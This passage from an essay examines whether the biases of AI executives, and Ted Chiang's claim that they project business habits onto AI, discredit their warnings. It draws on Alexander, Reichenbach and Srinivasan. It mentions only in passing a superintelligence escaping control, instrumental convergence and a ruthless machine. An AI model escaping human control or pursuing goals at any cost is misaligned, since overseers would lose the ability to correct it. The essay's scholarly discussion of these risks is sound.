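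In Alexander's view, people with a stake in a question may be badly biased or unusually well informed, and he admits that he has no clear principle for telling which matters more. If a medieval king debates with a Jew whether to expel the Jews from England, the Jew has far more at stake, but it would be monstrous to discount his opinion for that reason. Yet most people would discount a tobacco executive's opinion in a debate with a scientist about whether cigarettes are dangerous. The head of an AI company is probably both badly biased and unusually well informed.

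He does think pointing out a bias can help in some cases, but the projection thesis does poorly by most of his tests. It helps if the bias is news to the listener, as when somebody learns that a drug's maker paid for the study showing that it works, but everyone already knows that Musk runs companies. It also helps if someone has measured the bias, which nobody has done for projection onto AI. Finally, it helps if a less biased source is available, and here the critics have a practical suggestion, that governments should rely less on executives and more on researchers who don't work for them.

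Alexander makes an exception for trusted friends, and most values people's efforts to find their own biases. Sutskever and Brockman's email to Musk about his wish for control was closer to this than a journalist's criticism could be, because they knew him and were examining their own motives too. Chiang wanted his essay to work like a warning from a friend or a therapist, but his readers in Silicon Valley had no particular reason to see him as either.

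### Why one danger and not another

Genealogical criticism, which explains a belief by telling its history, is more useful for showing why people imagined one scenario and overlooked others than for refuting the belief. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces a widely accepted distinction between discovery and justification to a 1938 book by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Discovery is how someone comes to think of an idea, and justification is how people establish whether it is true. The genetic fallacy confuses the two. But researchers can only test ideas that somebody has thought of, so discovery affects what they end up knowing. If every chemist of Kekulé's time had dreamed of rings, experiments would still have shown which molecules were rings, but chemists might have taken much longer to consider other shapes.

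A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives an example from medicine. A scientist at a drug company is testing a new pill, and everyone there worries about one side effect that could keep the pill off the market. The scientist works honestly and proves that the pill doesn't cause it. But because the company wanted to show that the pill was safe, nobody spent much time on side effects the company had no reason to think about. Even though the proof is sound, it would be reasonable to ask for an independent study.

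Research on the dangers of AI may have a similar gap. If the billionaires who paid for some of the early work pictured the machine as a ruthless competitor, they may have neglected dangers in which the machine does exactly what its owner wants. This history would not make the argument about the chess robot any stronger or weaker. In the worked example, the person would keep the same probability that a superintelligence escapes control, but she might raise her estimate of some other danger she had hardly considered.

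Srinivasan also thinks that genealogies, besides testing whether beliefs are true, can show what a way of representing the world does, and so help people to change it. This is close to what Geuss called functional criticism. For instance, people who picture the danger as a contest between humanity and a machine may look to engineers for protection, while people who picture it as a contest between owners and everyone else may look to legislators. Both pictures could be accurate, and people who have seen only one may not realise they have a choice.

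Chiang's original question was of this kind. He asked why Silicon Valley imagined a machine that stops at nothing. Part of the answer may be instrumental convergence. A critic who thinks business habits explain the rest still has to name a neglected danger and argue for it on its merits, as Chiang did in 2023 when he warned about a perfectly obedient AI.
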